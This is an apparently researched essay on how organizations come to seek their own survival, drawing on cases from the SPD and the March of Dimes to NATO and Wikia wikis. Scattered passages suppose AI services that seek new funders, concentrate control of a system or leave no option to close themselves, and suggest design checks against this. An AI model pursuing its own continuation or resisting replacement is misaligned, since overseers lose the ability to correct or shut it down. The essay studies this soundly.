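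Finally, if donations become more important than medical fees, the clinic's board may replace a chief executive who is a good doctor with one who is a good fundraiser. This can happen even if the doctor never wanted a larger budget. Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* sets out the steps: the environment affects who has power inside the organization, those people choose and remove executives, and the executives shape what the organization does.

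These responses often replace one dependence with another. In 1959 Congress allowed the TVA to finance its electricity program by selling bonds, so it depended less on Congress and more on investors and customers. Suppliers and customers can also react. *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, a study of advertising agencies, found that when two agencies merged, their shared clients tended to withdraw.

### Budgets at the University of Illinois

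Dependence can also affect how an organization divides money among its own parts. In a 1974 study, Pfeffer and Salancik examined how much of the University of Illinois's general funds went to each of 29 departments over 13 years. Administrators could allocate these funds more freely than other money.

The researchers measured power by asking department heads to rate every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale, and by counting each department's seats on important university committees. The two measures largely agreed. The ratings correlated at about 0.6 with seats on the university research board, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

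More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget even after the researchers allowed for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Workload still mattered, but less for powerful departments, whose money and teaching staff followed changes in student demand for their courses less closely.

A companion paper on the same departments gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It looked at graduate fellowships, which the heads ranked as the scarcest and most important resource. The power ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fellowships a department received, but only 0.25 after allowing for objective criteria. With 29 departments, a correlation of 0.25 could easily be chance. Seats on the research board were more strongly correlated with fellowships, at 0.90 before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. But the board helped to hand out this kind of money, so its members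 may have voted for their own departments.

Departments' power seems to have come largely from outside money. A department's power rating had a correlation of 0.72 with its share of the university's restricted funds, which were mostly research grants and contracts, but only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did. In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, Salancik and Pfeffer defended this kind of politics as one of the few ways to keep an organization in line with its real situation. If a university can't pay its bills without grants, the departments that win them will get more say.

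Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found that politics also affected budgets at the University of Minnesota, mainly when money was scarce. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, units with an outside advisory board got larger increases. Committee seats made no clear difference, perhaps because none of the committees in the study allocated money.

Self-interest could explain much of this, since professors in a growing department gain colleagues, assistants and perhaps higher pay. But suppose a computer program divided the budget and was instructed to favor departments that attract grants. The same departments would get more than their workload justified, even if no department head asked for anything. So we can't tell from a correlation between power and budget whether departments lobbied successfully or a rule favored those that bring in grants.

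### Tests on companies

The theory was famous by 2005, when Casciaro and Piskorski argued in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* that it had become an "appealing metaphor" that was hard to test, partly because it mixed mutual dependence with power imbalance. Mutual dependence is the sum of how much two organizations depend on each other, and power imbalance is the difference.

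Suppose a carmaker's dependence on a steel mill is 8 out of 10, and the mill's dependence on the carmaker is 7. Their mutual dependence is the sum, 15, and the imbalance is the difference, 1. The carmaker also depends on a chip supplier at 8, but the chip supplier's dependence on the carmaker is only 1, so their mutual dependence is 9 and the imbalance is 7. The carmaker has equal reason to want a merger with either supplier. However, the mill would also gain security from a merger, while the chip supplier would give up a strong bargaining position. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain the argument, mutual dependence and imbalance both create a motive to merge, but mutual dependence makes it easier for the weaker company to overcome the stronger one's resistance.

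Mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000 fit this argument. Casciaro and Piskorski found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. An organization can therefore be under great pressure to secure a resource but badly placed to do so, and a lack of growth is poor evidence that the pressure is absent.

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, by Drees and Heugens, is a meta-analysis of about 150 studies. Organizations that depended more on others formed more alliances and joint ventures, shared more directors, merged more often and brought more production in-house. But the relationships were weak, with average correlations from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for shared directors. Even the strongest accounts for only about 3 percent of the differences between organizations.

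Alliances and shared directors were associated with greater autonomy, and greater autonomy with better performance, so executives who served only the owners would have reason to form alliances and share directors. Mergers and joint ventures had no clear link with autonomy after the researchers controlled for factors such as size and age. Drees and Heugens note that the only reason for many mergers is the chief executive's pride or desire for personal gain. Self-interest therefore remains a serious alternative to the theory as an explanation for mergers.

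In the meta-analysis, the two kinds of dependence had the same average correlation, 0.10, with forming some kind of arrangement, so the distinction between them may not apply widely. It may matter mostly for mergers, where a powerful partner has the most to lose by agreeing.

US merger guidelines became stricter in 1992, which helps to show whether companies turn to other arrangements when mergers become harder. Under the new guidelines, dependence became more closely associated with alliances, joint ventures and shared directors, which suggests that companies were looking for substitutes. But the association between dependence and mergers did not weaken, although it should have if companies were replacing mergers with these alternatives.

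### Pressure without a personal stake

According to resource dependence theory, the pressure comes from the organization's environment. The clinic may lose its grant whether its staff are ambitious people, people devoted to patients, or software. The theory therefore predicts that organizations will seek money and allies even when their members gain nothing personally. It also predicts that this behavior will change with the funding, so a clinic with a guaranteed grant should lobby less than one with the same staff that must apply every year.

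But a threatened grant changes nothing inside the clinic until someone notices the threat and acts on it. Pfeffer and Salancik gave a chapter of their book to how organizations learn about their environment. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, reviewed the field's main debates, including how much managers can choose and how much their circumstances constrain them. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that organizations mostly act without reflection and change too little, and that nearly all of them disappear within a few years. If that is even roughly right, many organizations under pressure never respond well enough to survive.

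Whoever notices the threat must also have a reason to care. The 12 percent in the clinic's calculation is a loss only to someone with a personal stake in next year's income or a task that continues into next year.

Replacing the chief executive is a partial exception, because the outsiders can be the ones who notice. Suppose software runs the clinic, and whenever the city dislikes the current version, it makes its grant conditional on a new one. After several replacements, the clinic may have software that is very good at pleasing the city, although no version aimed to protect the clinic's income. This is similar to the selection explanation, except that a single clinic changes and none has to close.

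In a larger system of AI services, a translation service would depend on electricity and computing power but would probably have no information about who pays for them. A budgeting service might. To test whether such information matters, one could threaten the funding of two identical automated offices and tell only one of them. If only the informed office looked for new funders, its knowledge of the threat would be the cause, and designers could limit what the budgeting service knows or what it may do about a shortfall. If both offices became better at attracting money after repeated replacements, limiting that information would not be enough, because the cause would be how the sponsor chooses the next version.

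## The German Social Democrats and volunteer wikis: how leaders and rules displace goals

The TVA had to satisfy outsiders who could block its work. Political parties and unions rely more on their own members, who can in principle vote out leaders who put the organization ahead of its purpose. The sociologist Robert Michels thought members could rarely do this in practice. Michels belonged to the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), and made it the main case in *Political Parties* (1911). The SPD wanted to make Germany democratic, so if a few people ended up running even this party, other organizations were unlikely to do better.

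### How a few leaders take over

Michels begins *Oligarchy*, a selection from the book, with the problem of size. Ten thousand members can't meet often enough to run a party, so they have to choose delegates. At first they watch the delegates closely. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, the head of the league needed four fifths of the votes to be elected, and a representative could not negotiate over wages without written authorization signed by every member. Some English unions chose delegates by lot.

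Choosing officials by lot stops working once the job requires skill. A union secretary has to know the law, and a member of parliament has to follow taxation and foreign policy. In 1906 a school opened in Berlin to train officials for the party and the unions. Of 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual labor.

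Officials also control much of what members hear. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, explains that party officials knew more about the party's affairs, ran its newspapers, and traveled at its expense to put their case. Ordinary members made this easier by staying away from meetings. Michels estimated that a local branch enrolled between a tenth and a thirtieth of the party's voters, and far fewer attended. In some German towns, the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and members often didn't notice.

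By this stage the party can't easily replace its leaders, and a leader can win an argument by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies gave up their seats after disagreeing with the rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three.

None of these steps requires a selfish leader. Michels wrote that, even ignoring leaders' efforts to protect their own interests, the principal cause of oligarchy, or rule by a few, is that parties can't do without expert leadership. He summed up this "iron law of oligarchy" as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Drochon points out that the German original is milder and refers only to a tendency to oligarchy.

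The last step in Michels's argument depends more on personal stakes. A worker who becomes a salaried official starts to live differently from former workmates and relies on the party for income. Michels concluded that such officials put the party's survival above its program, often with the best intentions. This is an example of goal displacement, in which people come to treat a means, such as a rule or the organization itself, as an end.

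Michels also recorded that even the SPD's radicals accepted its hierarchy, because they thought organization was the only way to achieve socialism and too valuable to sacrifice. This is the assigned-goal explanation for protecting the party, and an unpaid leader could have reasoned the same way.

The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, raised several objections in a letter of December 1910. Weber thought industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant than the members Michels knew from Marburg, a university town where the party was small and consisted largely of artisans and craftsmen. He also thought that power runs in both directions, as it does between a shoemaker who can make shoes and the customers who pay for them. SPD members paid dues and voted, so leaders who worked for better living conditions rather than revolution may have been doing what most members wanted, even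 though they had drifted from the party's official program.

### The vote for war credits

In 1914 the SPD had about a million members and was the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament. In the last days of July, its leaders called for protests against war. On August 3, its deputies decided by 78 votes to 14 to support war credits, the loans that would pay for the war, and the next day all the deputies voted for the credits, according to 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)* (2015).

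Michels took the vote as confirmation of his theory. He argued that Europe's socialist parties had not opposed the war because their own existence depended on their national states. But he wrote that chapter specially for the English edition, *Political Parties* (1915), when he already knew how the parties had voted, so the vote fits his theory but doesn't count as a successful prediction.

There is good evidence that the leaders were worried about the organization. Buse's *Ebert and the Coming of World War I* uses the diary of Friedrich Ebert, one of the party's two chairmen. The party sent Ebert and Otto Braun to Switzerland in case the government attacked the party, and the two men began planning how to pass information to and from Germany. On July 29 the Social Democrats assured the government that they planned no strikes or sabotage. Buse concludes that "an overriding concern with the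 existence of the organization" shaped the party's tactics during the crisis, along with other influences such as the party's gradual integration into German life.

This meets the standard for aiming to persist, since particular leaders saw a threat to the party and acted to reduce it. Their fear came partly from the party's past. The party had been illegal from 1878 to 1890, and Nettl argues in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* that it never stopped feeling like an outcast. In 1910 it had learned of plans to destroy it and arrest its leaders, although the government had no intention of moving against it in 1914. A party of the same size with a safer past might have behaved differently, which Michels's theory doesn't allow for.

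The vote itself may have had other causes. Hugo Haase, the party's other chairman, read out its reasons in the Reichstag. He said that the deputies were deciding how to defend the country against invasion, and that a Russian victory would endanger Germany's progress toward liberty (Haase 1914, *The Socialists Support the War*). Haase had been one of the firmest opponents of the credits, so the speech is better evidence of party discipline than of his own opinion. According to 1914-1918-online, the deputies did believe the war was defensive, and they also hoped for the political recognition they had long lacked. Buse also describes fatalism among Marxists, who expected capitalism to produce wars that no one could yet prevent. In *Ninetieth anniversary of the German SPD voting for war*, Schwarz (2004), writing from the revolutionary left, condemns the vote as an unprecedented betrayal.

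The events that followed fit Michels's theory poorly. Opposition among the deputies grew from 14 votes in August 1914 to 44 in December 1915, and in 1917 the party split. Ebert and the majority kept to a policy that was breaking up the organization, which they should have valued above everything else if Michels was right. They may have misjudged the danger, or feared the state more than a split. The deputies on both sides had seats and party careers to lose, so those stakes alone can't explain why they voted differently. The split also didn't follow the old line between revolutionaries and reformers, since the Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky and the leading reformist, Eduard Bernstein, both joined the new antiwar party.

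### Rules that become ends in themselves

Goals can also be displaced in an office where no one wants power. The sociologist Robert Merton explained how in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). An office needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. In time they treat the rules as absolute and forget what the rules were for. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the discipline that usually makes the office efficient keeps the staff from adapting, and the office fails.

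Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. Applicants had to live in the United States for five continuous years. Balchen had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, and the naturalization bureau would not assume that the expedition's base was American soil. Officials therefore ruled that he had not met the condition, though they gained nothing from this except knowing that they had applied the rule correctly.

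Merton's account still includes self-interest. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward officials for being careful, and colleagues who share the same prospects defend one another. Merton describes staff who resented a new superior and sent over more documents than anyone could sign. But he thought vested interests alone were too simple an explanation for such resistance. Officials also resist changes that others impose because they take pride in their craft, a motive he considered perhaps more important.

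Training and habit could make software rigid too. An AI service that has learned to reject every incomplete form might reject one even when the missing document no longer exists. (AI teams that drop constraints to reach a goal make the opposite mistake.) But rigidity is different from a drive to survive. If the rules include a procedure for closing the office, a perfect rule-follower will close it on schedule. Merton's process helps an organization survive only if its routines happen to keep it going, as with the program that renews the server contract every January.

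### A union with two parties

The best-known challenge to Michels came from a printers' union, the International Typographical Union (ITU). Lipset (1988), looking back on the research, recalls wondering as a student why so many reform movements became less democratic once they had power. Michels had the best answer Lipset could find, but the ITU seemed to contradict it because two permanent parties competed for its offices even though it was large.

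Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in the early 1950s and published *Union Democracy* in 1956. They interviewed 434 ordinary members in New York, along with the chairmen of print shops and the leaders of both parties. They sampled shops rather than individuals, which let them compare printers with similar backgrounds in different workplaces. These printers behaved differently depending on where they worked, so human nature alone does not explain the passivity Michels described among members.

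Lipset and colleagues thought several conditions kept the union democratic. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs and sports teams, where they learned to run an organization and heard news that did not come from union officers. Local unions were older than the international union and had kept much of their independence, so the party out of power could still win offices in some of them. Officers earned little more than skilled printers and had similar social standing, so an officer who lost an election could go back to the print shop without giving up much.

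That last condition fits the self-interest explanation, because leaders gave up office more easily when they had less to lose. But all the conditions were present in the same union, so the study can't isolate the effect of pay. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes the book as an extended rebuttal of Michels, but Lipset and colleagues thought few other unions met these conditions, so perhaps the book is better described as showing how much it takes to escape the iron law.

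The International Typographical Union (ITU) protected its own interests even though its members controlled it democratically. It insisted that newspapers pay printers to set advertising type the papers did not need, a practice the US Supreme Court allowed to continue in 1953. Union members can want to protect jobs as much as officials do, so a democratic organization can still resist change, particularly when the change threatens its members' livelihoods.

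### Leaders without salaries

The leaders in Michels's party earned a living from it. Volunteers make a better test because they have no income at stake. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, used every edit from 2004 to April 2010 to study 683 of the largest wikis (websites that users write and edit together) hosted by the company Wikia. Anyone could open an account on these wikis, and volunteer administrators held the formal positions of authority.

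Shaw and Hill separated two claims in Michels's theory. The first is structural: as an organization grows, a small, stable group monopolizes authority. The second is about goals: the leaders' interests diverge from those of other members, and the leaders impose their own. Shaw and Hill tested these claims with three measures:

- how likely a wiki was to add new administrators;
- how much administrative work the existing administrators did, given the total amount;
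- how many edits by experienced contributors the administrators undid, given how much those contributors wrote.

All three changed in the direction Michels would expect as the wikis grew. When the logarithm of the number of contributors rose by one, the odds of adding an administrator were 0.81 times as high as before. If this is the natural logarithm, a rise of one means about 2.7 times as many contributors, and tenfold growth would multiply the odds by about 0.62. A 1 percent increase in accounts went with 3 percent more administrative edits by administrators and 5 percent more reversals of experienced contributors' edits.

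The last two rates can't hold if a wiki grows much larger. At 3 percent for every 1 percent, a wiki that doubled in size would have about eight times as many administrative edits by administrators, even though the calculation keeps the total number of administrative edits constant. The direction of these results is more dependable than their size.

The study is good evidence that a few people can come to dominate an organization without being paid to run it. Administrators may still have a personal stake, because they may enjoy the status or feel that a wiki's founders own it. The findings could also have innocent explanations. A growing wiki may need few new administrators if it already has enough. The third measure, a count of how often administrators undo experienced contributors' edits, is the weakest evidence about goals because it doesn't distinguish imposing a personal preference from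 correcting a mistake.

The data also cover only large wikis on one company's platform, so wikis that failed early are missing. The results are averages, and Shaw and Hill found that some wikis were noticeably more democratic than others but could not say why. Some of the entrenchment may come from the platform's default settings. The media scholar Nathan Schneider has argued that most online communities run on software that gives founders and administrators power with no fixed term and no built-in way for members to remove them. A company could test this by making administrators' powers expire every year on half of its wikis and seeing whether the same people stayed in charge there.

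Later research has not settled how far the finding applies. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) says it is still unclear whether open-source software projects develop the same kind of hierarchy. Other researchers have studied rules rather than leaders. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) examines where communities get their rules. In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill studied hundreds of Wikia wikis and found that their norms tended to become entrenched over time, much as Merton would have expected. They also found support for an earlier claim about Wikipedia, that strict quality control may limit a community's growth by driving newcomers away.

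### Rule by a few and the drive to survive

Michels links the concentration of power in a few leaders to an organization's self-preservation, but in the later cases one appears without the other. Shaw and Hill did not measure wikis' survival or resources. Administrators who cared most about keeping their wiki alive would have good reason to welcome newcomers and promote some of them, yet the larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators, and the 2018 study suggests that strict control can hold a community back. A small group can therefore tighten its hold on an organization while weakening it. In the ITU, by contrast, power was spread among the members, and the union strongly defended their jobs.

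Rule by a few and the drive to survive also have different causes. Rule by a few can arise from size, skill and unequal information, which would affect AI services as well. If only one planning service had information about what all the others were doing, the rest of the system would depend on it even if it had no goal of gaining power. The ITU's experience suggests giving a second service the same information and letting it challenge the first. The drive to survive needs something more, such as a salary, an open-ended task or a learned habit. Without one of these, a service could control the whole system and still have no reason to oppose being replaced.

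Wikipedia offers a modest example of people coming to rely on a program that did nothing to keep itself in use. ClueBot NG finds vandalism and removes it, usually within seconds. It broke down for several periods in 2011, and the researchers Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that human editors still removed the vandalism eventually, but took almost twice as long overall.

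## The March of Dimes: a new mission after polio

Goal displacement can happen while an organization's original goal is still far off. A charity that achieves its goal still has staff, offices and donors, but no longer has a goal for them to support. In the classic case, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, funded the first effective polio vaccine and then turned to other diseases. Sociologists call this change goal succession.

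This case is hard for the assigned-goal explanation to account for because the foundation's task, unlike legal aid or drug safety, could be finished. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, created the foundation in January 1938. In his *Letter on Fund Raising for Infantile Paralysis*, he asked supporters to direct all their emphasis "toward one objective", the elimination of the disease as a national peril. People who cared only about that objective would have had no reason to keep the foundation going after achieving it.

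### The search for another disease

Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, led the foundation for more than 30 years. Volunteers did almost all the work of running its 3,100 local chapters, according to the March of Dimes's own history. The chapters raised money in small gifts from tens of millions of people. By 1954 the foundation was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat than cancer or heart disease, as PBS notes.

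Jonas Salk began developing the vaccine in 1951 with a grant from the foundation. That same year, O'Connor began to worry about what success would mean for it. Baghdady and Maddock (2008) use the foundation's archives to tell this story in *Marching to a Different Mission*. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the American Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future, and Glasser joined the staff in 1953.

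Glasser started with opinion research. In 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation and whether they would support it in other work. Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about their loyalty to it. The surveys suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health work if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. David Sills, also at Columbia, studied the volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), published the year before the foundation changed its mission. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what happens to volunteers' devotion once their job is done. O'Connor said that closing such an experienced and popular organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

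Glasser wrote 28 criteria for a new mission. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people of every region and class, so that millions would each give a little. He found 16 areas that urgently needed attention, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency, and later made a short list of geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects.

On April 12, 1955, the foundation learned that the vaccine worked. That day O'Connor told reporters that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the foundation was considering taking it on, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). But when O'Connor, Glasser and two other senior officials met in the Bahamas in November 1956, they rejected mental health. The foundation's research would have been of little use, stigma would have made fundraising hard,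 and volunteers would have had little to do. O'Connor thought that geriatrics would bore the chapters and look like welfare. Arthritis and birth defects fit better because both could disable children, who would need much the same rehabilitation as polio patients.

In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would take on arthritis and birth defects, while continuing its polio work and expanding its research on viruses and the nervous system. The March of Dimes's history describes this as a turn to birth defects, but the foundation did not concentrate on them until several years later.

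The four men chose fields that suited the foundation, not necessarily those with the greatest need. A charity that is good at virus research has good reason to look for diseases that viruses might cause, so the choice doesn't prove selfishness. But Baghdady and Maddock mention no one at the Bahamas meeting who argued for closing. Glasser's job was to worry about the foundation's future, which presupposed that it would have one. A planning service with the same instruction would probably have compared diseases just as carefully, even though it had no salary at stake. If its task had been to find the best use for the foundation's money and volunteers, it would also have had to consider giving them to another charity.

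### Ten years of falling donations

The public was less loyal than the surveys had suggested. Donations, which exceeded $64 million in 1954, fell for the next ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor stopped paying for that care in 1960, and headquarters merged chapters to save money. The chapters resisted the mergers, and more volunteers left than expected.

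Some of the foundation's work after 1955 still served its original goal. Polio patients needed care, and few teenagers sought the vaccine (Mawdsley, 2016). This unfinished work would have justified a smaller polio charity for some years, but not a program on arthritis.

The volunteers had no pay to lose, but they had friendships, local standing and patients they had helped. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation". A few men at headquarters, whose jobs covered the whole organization, came up with the plan for a new mission, and some volunteers left as the work changed. So the foundation's survival seems to have depended on someone having the job of planning what came next, rather than growing out of its thousands of narrow jobs.

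The foundation recovered after it narrowed its mission. It gave up its arthritis program in 1964. The next year it campaigned on birth defects alone, and donations rose for the first time in a decade. They did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation.

### NATO after the Cold War

O'Connor defended the foundation by arguing that it was worth more as a working organization than its people and money would be separately. Political scientists have made a similar argument about NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and many scholars expected NATO to break up too.

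*Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (Wallander, 2000) explains NATO's survival after the Cold War by distinguishing specific assets, which work well for one purpose or in one place, from general assets, which are useful for many. A naval base, for example, is valuable mainly if the next conflict is nearby, but an aircraft carrier can go elsewhere. An organization with many general assets can take on a new task more easily, so its members are more likely to adapt it than to start again.

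NATO's nuclear strategy and the large armies it kept ready in West Germany were specific to the Soviet threat, while its joint military command, shared technical standards and procedures for reaching agreement were general. One of those procedures let the secretary-general's office propose a decision that would go ahead unless a member country objected, and governments didn't like to be the one objecting.

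If Wallander is right, we would expect NATO to have given up assets specific to the Soviet threat and reused those that suited other missions, and it largely did. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO removed 80 percent of its shorter-range nuclear weapons. NATO used its existing command when it sent peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1995. It also shared its standards, down to the fittings on fuel hoses, with former enemies so that they could train together.

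But some of the new missions required NATO to develop lighter, more mobile forces, and an article published by NATO (2022) cites Afghanistan as a reminder that taking on a new task doesn't guarantee the right result. Wallander relied heavily on interviews with 15 American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and might therefore think well of its procedures. Even they attributed its survival in the first years after the Cold War to inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear. Wallander acknowledges that a single case can't show why some alliances adapt and others don't.

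NATO's bureaucrats may also have helped it survive. A Modern War Institute report argues that they played a pivotal part in its adaptation. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, accepts that organizations try hard to survive but points out that NATO lasts only as long as its sponsors, the member countries, want it to. They found it useful. If software had done all the staff work, they would still have had reason to reuse a command that had taken decades to build. NATO could therefore have survived even if nothing inside it had acted to preserve it.

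The same distinction helps explain the polio foundation's lean years. Its research program and national headquarters were general assets, but much of the public's generosity was specific to polio, a disease that parents feared every summer. Glasser had treated that generosity in his surveys as something the foundation could transfer to a new mission.

### The Townsend clubs and Freedom to Marry

Some organizations lose their cause and never find another. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began writing letters to a local newspaper proposing a pension for the elderly, and within five months he had started a social movement, according to History News Network. His plan would have paid retired people over 60 $200 a month if they spent the money promptly. Congress instead passed the more modest Social Security Act in 1935, and the movement gradually lost momentum.

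The Townsend organization had a political purpose, but the sociologist Sheldon Messinger (1955) found that its remaining clubs drifted into social activities. Members may have kept coming for the company, which would not have been a reason for AI services in their place to keep meeting. The clubs also had less to adapt to a new purpose than the polio foundation, which had a large income and a research program.

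Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, had money and experienced staff when it finished its work. The lawyer Evan Wolfson launched it in 2003 with help from a $2.5 million foundation grant, according to the group's own history. On June 26, 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples nationwide had the right to marry. Associations Now (2015) reported within days that the group would close. Two weeks after the ruling, more than a thousand people attended a party celebrating the victory and marking the group's "going out of business".

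The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported in October that the group had closed its Washington office and stopped taking donations through its website. Most of its staff of about 30 were due to leave by December, according to Reason, which called the closure unusual among activist groups. The group's last day of business was February 29, 2016. The Dallas Voice reported that by then it had arranged to give its archives to Yale University and had put its lessons for other campaigns online.

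Wolfson wrote that closing the group fulfilled a promise made while building it. Most of the evidence for this promise is Wolfson's own account after the victory, but the group did have a single public goal from the start. A second marriage campaign, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, announced the same summer that it was closing, according to Windy City Times' *AFER shutting down* (2015).

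By Wallander's reasoning, Freedom to Marry should have been easy to adapt, since fundraisers and organizers can work for many causes. But transferable skills also make an organization easier to close, because its staff can work elsewhere. Larger gay rights groups already existed, and some wanted to hire Freedom to Marry's staff.

### Saving jobs or saving a useful organization

A simple comparison shows why the polio foundation's survival says so little about its leaders' motives. Let v be the good an organization would do in a new field, a the cost of adapting it, and w the good that its money and people would do elsewhere if it closed. Leaders with no personal stake should continue when

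v − a > w

If continuing is also worth b to the leaders personally, they will continue when

v − a + b > w

Suppose v is 30 and a is 5, so the new mission is worth 25. If w is 20, both selfish and unselfish leaders continue. If w is 28, unselfish leaders close the organization, but leaders with a personal stake of 6 keep it open. Leaders' motives therefore matter only when the money and people would do somewhat more good elsewhere.

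No one knows what w was for the polio foundation, since its donors might otherwise have given their dimes to cancer research or kept them. The foundation's later success does not show that it was worth preserving. Wallander warns against this kind of inference about alliances, because it would justify anything that happened to survive.

The foundation's arthritis program shows more clearly how its leaders behaved when another organization could do the work. A smaller charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, had proposed a merger before the 1958 announcement. Its chapters then rejected the plan and asked O'Connor to stay out of the field for a year while the two sides talked. O'Connor refused, saying diseases are not "the personal property of individual organizations". But in 1964 he handed the arthritis program to a reorganized version of that charity. He seems to have cared about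 the cause as well as his own organization, although he lost little by the handover. The foundation still had birth defects to work on, and its director of medical care became the reorganized charity's president.

A stronger test in 1956 would have been to offer everyone at headquarters an equally good job at another health charity, and to offer O'Connor the leadership of one. If they had still wanted to keep the foundation open, pay and position could hardly have been the main reason. Someone with nothing to gain could also have read Glasser's surveys, with the freedom to recommend closure. If that person had also recommended a new mission, O'Connor's claim that the organization was worth saving would be much more convincing.

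Freedom to Marry partly meets the first condition, because its staff were in demand elsewhere. That may be why they accepted the closure, but the promise to close may have mattered more. To tell which mattered more, we would need a campaign that made the same promise but whose staff had no other jobs to go to.

Planned closures are important evidence that a capable organization doesn't always look for new work. They are also easy to overlook because, unlike the March of Dimes, a charity that finished its work and closed in 1958 has no archive or publicity department.

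It also matters when an organization decides what to do after it succeeds. O'Connor had several years' warning that polio might be beaten, but he began planning when the foundation already had thousands of chapters and a large staff. Freedom to Marry, by Wolfson's account, made the decision while it was still being built, so employees and donors could know what to expect. The designers of an AI system could also decide in advance what counts as finished, who confirms it and who receives the system's data and tools. Otherwise a planning service might have to decide these things itself, and if its instruction were to find the system's next task, closing the system would not be an option.

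## Tea tasters, USAID and DOGE: which public bodies survive

A charity's leaders can close it themselves, as Freedom to Marry's did, but a public body usually continues until its sponsor acts. Congress created the Board of Tea Experts in 1897 to keep bad tea out of the United States. Critics were calling the board a waste of money by the time of the Nixon administration, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Officials tried for about 20 years to close it before Congress abolished it in 1996.

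### Who kept the tea board going

The board set standards of quality and purity, and FDA inspectors checked every imported lot against them, according to Dewitt's history of the law. Its members' jobs were about as narrow as any in government. Six outside experts met in Brooklyn for two days to taste tea, and each received $50 a year plus expenses. The FDA also employed four tasters of its own.

Congress once voted to forbid any spending on the board, and the Senate thought this had ended it. According to The Pharma Letter, the board survived because Congress separately raised the fee that the tea industry paid for inspections, and the industry began paying the outside experts' costs. Senator Harry Reid complained that taxpayers still covered about two thirds of the program's $200,000 a year, including the $68,600 salary of Robert Dick, the FDA chemist in charge.

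The tea trade was therefore probably the board's most important defender. Its payments don't prove that it lobbied, since Congress set the fee, but importers had reasons to want a federal test, which reassured customers and may have kept out cheaper competitors. The outside experts are unlikely to have defended the board for the sake of $50 a year. Dick had more to lose, but according to The Pharma Letter he had already run the board for 56 years, so he had little career left to protect. The importers would have had the same reasons to pay for the test if a machine had tasted the tea, so the case fits the dependence explanation better than the self-interest explanation.

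The board closed after Congress removed its money and its legal basis. FDA's *Revocation of Regulations Under the Tea Importation Act* (1998) records that the agency's budget for fiscal 1996 included nothing for the board. In April 1996 Congress repealed the 1897 law. The earlier vote had left that law in place, so the FDA still had to inspect tea, and the industry could help pay for the inspections.

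### Expiry dates

Congress had already tried to stop advisory committees, a large class of public bodies, from lasting by default. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an advisory committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a different term.

But they can renew a committee any number of times, and renewal can become a routine task, like renewing the server contract in the automated office. A 30-year-old committee with a two-year term has been renewed 14 times, perhaps because its advice is valuable, or perhaps only because someone routinely files the paperwork.

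Expiry dates seem to have a limited effect on how long other public bodies last. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) studied 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Eleven had a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless the sponsor extends it. Those eleven lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 years for the others.

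A public body may close more reliably when it finishes its work than when its term expires. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) studied federal agencies created after the Second World War, including some with a specific job to finish, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which dealt with failed savings institutions. In any given year, these temporary agencies were about 3.7 times as likely to close as otherwise similar ones. However, eleven New Deal bodies are too few for a firm comparison.

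### Two counts that seem to disagree

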